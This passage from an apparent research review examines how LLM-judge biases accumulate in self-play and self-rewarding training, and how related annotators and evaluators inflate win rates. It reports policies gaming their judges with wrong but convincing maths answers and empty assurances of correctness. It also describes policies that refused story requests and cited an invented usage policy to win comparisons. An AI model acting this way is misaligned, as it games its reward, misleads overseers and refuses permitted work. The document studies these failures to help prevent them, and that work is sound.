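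The rating prompt may also add a consistent error, because it always lists the teacher response last, after the policy's five. If GPT-4o scores the last candidate too high or too low, the error affects the teacher response on every prompt and would change how often the policy learns from the teacher's text instead of its own. Shuffling the candidates would have prevented this without extra annotation.

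Because GPT-4o tends to rate its own responses highly, Tsai and colleagues accepted a smaller margin when the policy beat the teacher. This may correct a bias if the teacher's responses were overrated, but it may introduce one if they deserved their ratings.

### What a run costs

Scoring all the candidates together keeps the number of queries low. For UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts, Tsai and colleagues needed about 128,000 calls to GPT-4o, half to write the teacher responses and half to score the candidates. Comparing the candidates in pairs, in both orders, would have taken about 1.9 million calls. Scoring them together did lose some data, because GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores and the researchers had to discard those prompts. A full run of three rounds took 35 to 45 hours, using four A100 graphics processors for sampling and training.

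The larger run by Rosset and colleagues was far more expensive, at roughly $240,000 before training. Each of its six rounds cost about $34,000 for annotation and $6,000 for sampling. The researchers warn that an annotation error in one round carries over into the next, and that the only remedy is to restart from the round where it began.

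## How repeated training enlarges a judge's errors

A judge's bias matters in on-policy training only if it changes which candidate wins, so a bias that raises every candidate's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. When the bias does change the winner, training makes responses like that winner more common in the next round, where the same judge favours them again.

### Biases that cancel and biases that accumulate

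Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus b to the score of any response it wrote. If the policy judges its own samples, every candidate gets the bonus, and under the Bradley-Terry model the probability that one beats another is

σ((r(y₁) + b) − (r(y₂) + b)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

The bonus cancels out when the two responses' scores are compared, however large it is. It would let more responses pass a minimum score like the one in DNO, but it couldn't change which response is preferred.

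Adding a teacher response makes the bonus affect the judge's choice again, because the candidates now have different authors. If b is 0.5, a policy that judges itself would choose its own response over an equally good teacher response 62% of the time, so it would learn too little from the teacher. In the main DNO experiments, the annotator also wrote the teacher responses, so the same bonus would push the policy towards the annotator's text.

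A preference for a trait that varies among the samples does not cancel. Suppose half of a policy's answers about the blue sky open with a friendly remark and half go straight to the explanation. The two kinds are equally good, but the judge prefers the friendly kind 55 times in 100. SPPO's update rule, in which a response gains probability according to its win rate, gives a simple illustration. If p is the share of friendly answers and two answers of the same kind tie, the win rates are:

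friendly = 0.5p + 0.55(1 − p)

direct = 0.45p + 0.5(1 − p)

The difference is 0.05 whatever the value of p, so each exact update multiplies the odds of a friendly answer by exp(0.05η). With a step size η of 10, that is a factor of 1.65 per round. The table gives the share of friendly answers:

| Judge's preference, friendly to direct | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
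| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52 to 48 | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 88% |
| 55 to 45 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% | 99% |

The judge's small bias is the same in round 10 as at the start, but its effect accumulates because each round trains the policy produced by the previous one. The middle row could also describe a case in which people prefer the direct answer by 53 to 47, and a 5-point bias makes the judge favour the other answer. Training would then move the policy steadily towards the kind of answer that people like less.

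Real training runs do not match these figures, because the step size is arbitrary, no run solves the update exactly, and a penalty for moving away from the original policy would limit the drift. But the direction of the drift is realistic. Responses grew longer in the SPPO and DNO runs, and the effect of a judge's preference for familiar text would accumulate in the same way.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

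So far the judge has stayed the same while the policy changed. If one model is both policy and judge, each round of training changes the judge as well. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) hoped that a model that became better at following instructions would also become a better judge, because judging is itself a task the model is instructed to do.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model evaluate responses that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations that agreed with the people. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and scored each one three times on a 5-point rubric. The researchers averaged the scores and trained the model with DPO on the best and worst responses. GPT-4 was the evaluator for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench:

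| Measure | After fine-tuning | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories, out of 10 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
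| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The policy's win rate doubled, but its responses also became more than twice as long, and the win rates were not corrected for length. Some of the gain was probably real, because the researchers also preferred the later models when they compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote which.

The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. The judge's agreement with people rose by 3 points on a test set of 541 examples, compared with nearly 14 points from the initial fine-tuning on judging examples. People had written the responses in that test, so it doesn't show how well the model ranked its own samples. Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-training and expected the gains to level off.

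### Meta-Rewarding and a judge that drifts

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to postpone that point by training the judge directly. In a third role, as meta-judge, the same model compares two of its own evaluations of one response and picks the more accurate. DPO then trains the model on pairs of evaluations as well as pairs of responses.

The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the judging examples from the earlier study. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and evaluated every response eleven times. To stop responses growing, the researchers chose the shortest response among those with scores near the top and rejected the longest among those near the bottom. They applied the same rule to a Self-Rewarding run for comparison:

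| Round | Self-Rewarding: AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Self-Rewarding: Arena-Hard | Meta-Rewarding: AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Meta-Rewarding: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 24.2 | 25.5% | 24.2 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 23.2 | 27.9% | 25.1 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 26.3 | 32.7% | 27.4 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 28.2 | 35.5% | 27.6 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 27.3 | 39.4% | 29.1 |

Self-Rewarding almost stopped improving in the fourth round, while Meta-Rewarding gained another 4 points on AlpacaEval. Their final Arena-Hard scores are too close to tell which method did better.

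It isn't clear that better judging explains the difference. On 170 pairs of responses from the original Llama model, the final Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the untrained model and 50% expected by chance. Agreement was higher when each judge picked the best and worst of seven responses, as it does in training, but the two methods' rates were nearly equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

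Training made one of the meta-judge's biases much stronger. When two evaluations gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores, and its average for responses from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. These responses all came from the same untrained model, so their quality had not changed.

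As scores rise, the judge loses its ability to tell good responses from very good ones, because the scale ends at 5 and both crowd together at the top. Without that limit, an equal rise for every response would cancel out, as the authorship bonus does. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they name this crowding and the meta-judge's growing position bias as limits on further progress.

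The length rule worked much better. Turning it off for the last round of Meta-Rewarding raised the average response length from 2,003 to 2,212 characters. A developer can use such a rule against a trait only after identifying it.

### Where self-rewarding stops helping

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) says that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematical tasks. Its method has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole responses.

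Other methods use no verdict and instead reward the model for being confident, or for giving the same answer in most of its samples. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on its own certainty repeated the word "Understanding" until it ran out of space. Another model, rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own samples, wrongly answered "0" to a problem. Every sample could give that answer, so it earned the highest possible reward.

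A policy whose wrong answers look right is harder to catch than these failures, because the training reward rises just as it would if the policy were improving. Random noise in the scores can also produce a misleading rise. If a developer repeatedly keeps whichever version scored highest, that version will often have scored well partly by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that the scores from such loops consistently overstated progress. It recommends scoring the first and last versions on items not used in the selection. With 64 items, this check took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself.

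Evaluating the policy on new items corrects for luck, but if the same judge scores them, the results will not reveal a bias in the judge that the policy has learned to satisfy. Detecting that bias requires a standard from outside the training loop.

### The hidden-check experiment

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used as that standard the answer key to a set of maths problems, which neither the judge nor the training had access to. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them itself. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, a program checked the trained model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the key.

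GSM8K is easy for a model of this kind, so Zhou made it hard artificially. The policy had to reply in a fixed data format with its built-in reasoning turned off, which left it plenty of room to make mistakes. These are the results before and after self-play, averaged over three runs:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
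| Gap, in percentage points | 50.7 | 73.5 |

The judge came to accept nearly every answer, although four in five were still wrong. In the run for which Zhou gives a full breakdown, it accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly organised, with mistakes in the arithmetic. Over five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

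A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the key. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy stayed almost the same, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO alone. Accuracy rose by only about 3 points even with perfect labels because this training was too short to teach much arithmetic. The flat accuracy in the self-judged run is therefore weaker evidence against self-judging than the rise in accepted errors.

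### Errors that convince other judges

A policy might simply have learned the peculiarities of its own judge. To test this, Zhou had other models judge the same answers. None of them had taken part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% |
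| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 43.8% → 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more of the errors after training, though the increase was much smaller for Llama than for the Qwen models. The three families had all accepted many of the same wrong answers before self-play, so the training enlarged a weakness they already shared. But 117 of the 255 wrong answers that all three began to accept were to questions where none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

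Using the three judges together as the training reward did not help, because the policy learned to exploit the mistakes they have in common. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

The effect does not appear in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose from 65% to between 81% and 86% while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance did not rise.

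### Why accurate policies are less exposed

Let acc be the policy's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The acceptance rate is acc · (1 − FNR) + (1 − acc) · FPR, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

gap = (1 − acc) · FPR − acc · FNR ≤ 1 − acc

Zhou calls this limit falsifiable, but it is true by arithmetic, since a judge cannot accept more than 100% of the answers. The experiments add how close the gap comes to the limit:

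| Setting | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed, Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed, Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Harder variants of GSM8K, with reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

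With reasoning allowed, the gap was small because the policy made few mistakes. The judge still accepted 54% of those mistakes. A newer model that solves GSM8K almost perfectly would show almost no gap on that benchmark, but it could show a large one on problems near the limit of its ability, the problems developers most want it to learn from.

Zhou found a similar result in code, without suppressing reasoning and without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, and Zhou kept the one that the same model rated highest. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. The share of selected programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. On-policy methods also build their pairs by choosing the best of many samples, so a larger sample can select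 more strongly for errors that the judge misses.

### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the test problems on its own, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it saw. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which a judge that reads an answer first tends to assess whether it looks plausible instead of working out the problem. Even when told to recalculate the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after self-play.

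In *commit-first judging*, the judge writes down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and accepts the candidate only if the two match. On 128 questions, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though the candidate remained visible in the prompt. For a Llama-3.1-8B judge, the share fell to 3.5%.

If the judge really works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This gives a second limit:

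FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong

A judge that solves 93% of the problems and checks each candidate answer against its own independent solution can accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The recalculating judge accepted ten times that share, so the candidate answer must have influenced its supposedly independent solution.

Extra computation may also explain part of the improvement. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens and gave its score before its explanation, while the independent solver in the Gemma experiments could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Zhou's comparisons do not fully separate the benefit of answering first from the benefit of having more tokens to reason with.

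The method also prevented inflation when it supplied the training reward. Zhou used its strictest form, in which the judge never sees the candidate and a program compares the answers. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed nearly flat, as it had in the short run with the answer key.

Answering first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. In the test with 16 programs, committing to a solution widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 59 to 64 points but narrowed Qwen3-8B's from 38 to 23. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the policy. In the maths experiment they probably made different errors, because the judge could reason and the policy could not. A policy that judges itself with the same amount of reasoning would be more likely to repeat its errors when judging.

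### Self-assigned rewards that did raise accuracy

In other experiments, training on a model's own verdicts has produced real improvement. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the model judged each solution without an answer key. The judge was given only the final expression, so the policy could not raise its score with a persuasive explanation.

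The result depended on the wording of the judge prompt. With three of the four prompts, the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and true performance suffered. With the most explicit prompt, the judge's reward stayed close to the reward computed by a program, and performance rose by about 20%, as it did when the program supplied the reward.

Simonds and colleagues then had Qwen write, solve and judge its own integration problems. Its score on the MIT Integration Bee, a university calculus competition, reached 43%, which they report as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain is a rough estimate. They suspect that the frozen judge was preventing further improvement. A stronger reasoning model with GPT-4o as its judge improved from 50% to 67% and was still improving when they stopped training it, although GPT-4o itself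 scored only 42%.

Countdown and integration problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Evaluating a Countdown expression takes a few steps, and differentiating a proposed integral shows whether it is right. A judge with enough room to do these checks can be reliable on problems it could not solve. Commit-first judging loses this advantage.

The length of training also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. The reward was the model's own probability of answering "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers. Updating the judge along with the policy made little difference compared with freezing it.

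When training continued well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances that the answer must be correct. Averaging the reward over four models from different families did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answers to 10% of the questions kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it slipped only slightly.

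These results are more consistent with Zhou's than they first appear. A judge's verdicts can contain enough information to improve a policy for a while, especially if the policy already has abilities that it seldom uses. Later, exploiting the judge's mistakes may become the easiest remaining way to raise the reward. A developer can stop training before the collapse only by measuring accuracy against answers that the judge did not supply.

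### Critics that learn from checkable tasks

Many developers want to train on both checkable tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, and subjective ones, such as requests for stories or advice. For Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, Moonshot AI used the checkable tasks to maintain the judge for the subjective ones. Programs and answer keys determined the policy's reward on maths, logic and code. On subjective tasks, the model acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of its responses against written rubrics.

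The developers first fine-tuned the critic on a mixture of preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating it on the policy's latest responses to the checkable prompts, where they knew which responses were correct. These updates keep the critic current with the policy's style, which avoids the staleness that Guo and colleagues found in reward models. They also regularly correct the critic using information from outside the loop.

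Kimi K2's developers argue that better judgment on checkable tasks carries over to subjective ones. The model ranked highest among open models in a public poll in July 2025, with more than 3,000 votes, but that result reflects the whole model, not the critic's contribution alone. The results for J1 are discouraging, because training that judge on pairs with known winners improved its RewardBench score much more than its agreement with people.

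The rubrics forbid some known exploits, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good. But they also penalise disclaimers and hedging, which the developers acknowledge may favour confident answers even when the question is uncertain. Samples from the same policy vary in confidence, so this preference would accumulate over training, as the preference for friendly openings did.

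A more cautious design lets the checkable reward decide first. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, uses the sum

total reward = outcome reward + α · share of comparisons won

The outcome reward depends on the known answer. The critic that compares answers is a copy of the policy, which the researchers update only occasionally. If the outcome reward is 0 or 1 and α is below 1, no wrong answer can score higher than a correct one, so the critic affects only the ranking of answers with the same outcome.

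*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict what a computer environment will return. It warns that a policy can raise its judge's scores by inserting praise for its own prediction. A program checks the parts of the output that have only one correct value, so self-praise cannot raise the score there, but the judge still scores the rest.

### When no single answer is correct

Some tasks, such as explaining why the sky is blue, have no final answer to match, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot be computed. Commit-first judging fails for the same reason. If the judge wrote its own explanation first and accepted only similar ones, it would reward responses for resembling its own. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work. Fixing the rubric beforehand would stop the judge from adjusting its standards to suit a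 persuasive response, but the judge's preferences would still shape the rubric.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers some evidence that the form of the comparison matters. It trains Qwen3-4B on writing, with a frozen copy of the model comparing responses on one rubric item at a time. The model's score for repeated phrases fell from 11.5 to 7.5 with this training, but rose to 13.6 with an ordinary rubric reward. The ordinary reward also led to stray characters in the middle of stories. Less repetition is a good sign, but it does not show that the stories were better.

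Training a critic still depends on a judge. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic suggests improvements to a response, the policy revises it, and the critic's reward depends on whether a separate judge finds the revision better. The judge's biases therefore reach the policy through the critic.

In one failure on open-ended tasks, the judge seemed to be working well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, a strong open model, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then used those judges to train policies. When the judges gave a score immediately, the training reward rose but gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell. When the judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, even on new prompts.

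The policies fooled the judges by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. One such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to the judge prompt to prevent manipulation. Using a stronger judge, a different evaluator and unseen prompts did not expose the trick, although a person who had asked for a story would have noticed immediately that the response didn't contain one.

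## Measuring the gains when annotator and evaluator are related

Self-play papers usually report progress as a win rate judged by a language model. Often the same model, or a related one, also labelled the training pairs. Training then moves the policy towards whatever outputs the annotator prefers, and each step in that direction raises the win rate.

The example judge prefers a friendly opening 55 times in 100, although friendly and direct answers are equally good. After ten rounds, nearly all the policy's answers are friendly, compared with half of the starting model's. If the same judge compares the two models, the trained one wins (0.5 + 0.55) / 2 = 52.5% of the time. An evaluator without this preference would rate them equally. One trait adds only 2.5 percentage points, but a judge has many small preferences. With ten independent traits of this strength, whose effects add up as Bradley-Terry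 scores, the win rate would reach about 73% with no change in quality.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the judge or a related model wrote the training text. A teacher model answers a set of prompts, and a student model learns from the answers. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates the student because of the judge's relation to the teacher. The teacher and judge may be the same model, one may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or both may belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

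In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the pre-trained versions, which had not been through instruction tuning on other models' text. The three teachers then judged the students against each other. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the two Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini got these win rates:

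| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Mean of the two judges | 45.95% | 54.05% |

For each student, the leakage score takes the win rate from its own teacher and calculates how far this lies above the mean, as a share of the mean:

GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%

Gemini's student: (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 = 16.9%

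The leakage score is the average of the two, 18.4%. Each judge was only about 9 points from the mean, so the score does not mean that a judge added 18.4 points to a win rate. The score also doesn't show which judge is biased, since an unbiased GPT-4o and a very biased Gemini could produce the same result. Two judges that overrate the same student equally would produce a score of zero.

These are the scores for all the pairs of teachers, averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard:

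| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Gemini appears in all three of the highest rows. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions, Gemini's verdicts also showed the strongest bias towards its own student, and Llama's the weakest. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama may mean that neither favours its own student, or that the two models have similar preferences.

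Li and colleagues then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students:

| Relation of teacher to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
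| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, the researchers trained new Mistral models on answers written by the first students. None of these answers came directly from GPT-4o or Gemini, yet leakage hardly fell. A developer therefore also needs to know which models' outputs the teacher was trained on, and companies seldom disclose this.

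The low score in the last row may instead be due to its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, being weaker than those in the row above. A judge that guesses more often moves every win rate towards 50%, which lowers the leakage score even if the judge is no fairer.

### Text leaks more than labels

The score depended heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% above. DPO started from a model fine-tuned on human-written data and used pairs of responses labelled by each teacher. It gave an average score of 5.2%, and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, without training on them, gave −2.7%.

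The DPO figure is the closest to self-play, where most of the training signal comes from labels. But it comes from a single round. A judge's preferences accumulate over repeated rounds, so several rounds of labels from one annotator could leak considerably more than 5%. Methods that add teacher responses to the candidates leak through the text as well as the labels. Mixing the teacher's text with other data reduced leakage in proportion to the teacher's share, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

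The judges' bias towards their own students seems to come mainly from style. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers better than chance, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

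A warning does little to help a judge that cannot recognise answers from a model trained on its output. Li and colleagues tested remedies on human-labelled pairs that included answers from models trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 erred in favour of the target model than against it. The difference was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt, 18.3 with a warning and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Estimating the bias from similar held-out comparisons and subtracting it reduced the difference much more, to 7.3. Paraphrasing gave 18.7, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of rewriting in the other experiment.

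### Annotators and evaluators in published self-play

The main self-play methods differ greatly in their exposure to leakage:

| Training run | Annotator | Teacher text | Evaluator on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Link to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO (2024) | PairRM | None | GPT-4 Turbo | Indirect, through PairRM's training data |
| Direct Nash Optimization (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Same model, through labels and text |
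| Direct Nash Optimization (2026), main runs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Same model, through labels and text |
| Direct Nash Optimization (2026), open annotators | Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral Large 2 | Not recorded | GPT-4o | No known link through labels, unknown through text |
| Self-Rewarding models (2024) | The policy itself, from Llama 2 70B | None | GPT-4 | No known link |

Self-Rewarding models avoid this problem, but in SPPO, GPT-4's preferences could reach the policy through PairRM. Wu and colleagues describe PairRM as trained on human preference data, but the model's page, Hugging Face's *PairRM* (2023), also lists UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. The effect is probably small, because only GPT-4's labels passed along this route and UltraFeedback was one of six listed datasets. S-SPPO, the later refinement by Chen and colleagues, has the same link to GPT-4.

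Direct Nash Optimization is the method most exposed to bias from a related annotator and evaluator. In the 2026 runs, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response in 23% to 67% of each round's new pairs. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured gain may reflect similarity to GPT-4o, which also scored the responses.

The runs with open annotators give a rough idea of how much the labels could contribute. The Llama policy's length-controlled win rate against answers from the older GPT-4-0613 rose by 20.5 points with GPT-4o's labels and by 9.3 with Llama 3.1 70B's. GPT-4o was the evaluator both times. It may have favoured the policy trained on its own labels, or its labels may have been better. The Mistral runs show no such gap, finishing at 38.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 38.7% with Mistral Large's.

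Some of the resulting rankings are hard to believe. The 8B Llama policy trained with GPT-4o's labels beat Llama 3.1 70B on all four reported win rates, including 70.2% to 55.2% against GPT-4-0613. Tsai and colleagues do not claim that the 8B model is better. Leakage from GPT-4 cannot fully explain such results, because SPPO's 8B Llama model also outscored Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval 2.0, by 38.8% to 34.4%, without using any GPT-4 text or direct GPT-4 labels. The benchmark has other weaknesses. For example, a constant, uninformative output has scored highly on it.

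### The weak-teacher critique

Sharma questioned the gains from AI feedback for a different reason, suggesting that GPT-4's preferences might help only because the earlier fine-tuning used answers from a weaker teacher, GPT-3.5.

To test this, Sharma compared two ways of training base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families, using one set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. The first was plain fine-tuning on a teacher's answers to all the prompts. The second, the feedback pipeline, fine-tuned each model on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, it paired a teacher answer with one from the fine-tuned model, had a critic choose between them, and trained the model on these choices with DPO.

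With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic, training on the critic's feedback raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat that pipeline for every base model, and feedback added little when GPT-4 was also the teacher. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

A simulation by Sharma suggests why. A student chose from 100 possible actions, with its choices centred around the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Training the student on comparisons of its own samples improved it, but those samples seldom included good actions, so imitating the teacher worked better. This argument is weaker for self-play, where each round samples from an improved policy.

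The experiment has a leakage problem too, because the critic was also the evaluator and used the same prompt template in both roles. Sharma expected this to favour preference training, which makes the success of plain fine-tuning look more impressive. Li and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning on a judge's text leaked over four times as much as DPO on its labels, so GPT-4 may have overrated the models fine-tuned on its answers. Using Claude as teacher, critic and evaluator repeats the problem. The finding that feedback adds little after fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers is less vulnerable, because both models in that comparison had learned from GPT-4's text.

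Later evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning on strong answers nearly matched preference training in Pan and colleagues' experiments but fell far behind it in the original experiments on Direct Nash Optimization. Tsai and colleagues still measured a gain without any teacher text, but they did not fine-tune a model on GPT-4o's answers for comparison. A fair test would need that comparison and an evaluator unrelated to GPT-4o.

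### Designing a sound evaluation

The evaluator should come from a different model family than the annotator, the teacher and, preferably, any model they learned from. A smaller gain under the new evaluator may reflect leakage, but random errors also pull a win rate towards 50%. A developer can distinguish the two explanations by checking each evaluator against the same human labels.

Using several annotators is another way to weaken the link between annotator and evaluator. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to estimate how large and how certain the difference was in each UltraFeedback pair. Those estimates set β for each pair in ordinary offline DPO. The length-controlled win rate improved for two of four models compared with DPO using a single tuned β. UltraFeedback's labels still determined which response was preferred, so GPT-4's original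 preferences remained in the data.

Measured gains also depend on whether the evaluator rates responses separately or compares them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the two methods disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. Whether models were trained on ratings or rankings also strongly affected their evaluation scores. SPPO's Mistral results show a similar contrast. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, which uses pairwise comparisons, rose from 12.6 to 23.3. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer separately, it went from 7.51 to 7.59 out of 10, after falling to 7.21 in the first round. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so it could miss a modest improvement, but an improvement that nearly doubles the Arena-Hard score should be detectable on MT-Bench too.

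Human comparisons avoid leakage between models, but they need a large enough sample. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from a tie takes about 400 comparisons. AI feedback has passed a human evaluation like this before, in Guo and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training.

Researchers can check the regression behind length-controlled scores by computing win rates at matched length. Tsai and colleagues did not validate that regression for responses as long as theirs. Keeping only prompts on which two models write similar amounts is simple, but few prompts would qualify when one model writes five times as much as the other. Giving both models the same word limit keeps all the prompts, but it tests the models under an instruction that users rarely give.

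Tests with checkable answers can show that a gain is entirely false, as in Zhou's self-judged maths runs. They can also reveal a loss that the win rate does not show, such as the drop in maths accuracy in Lanchantin and colleagues' online chat model.

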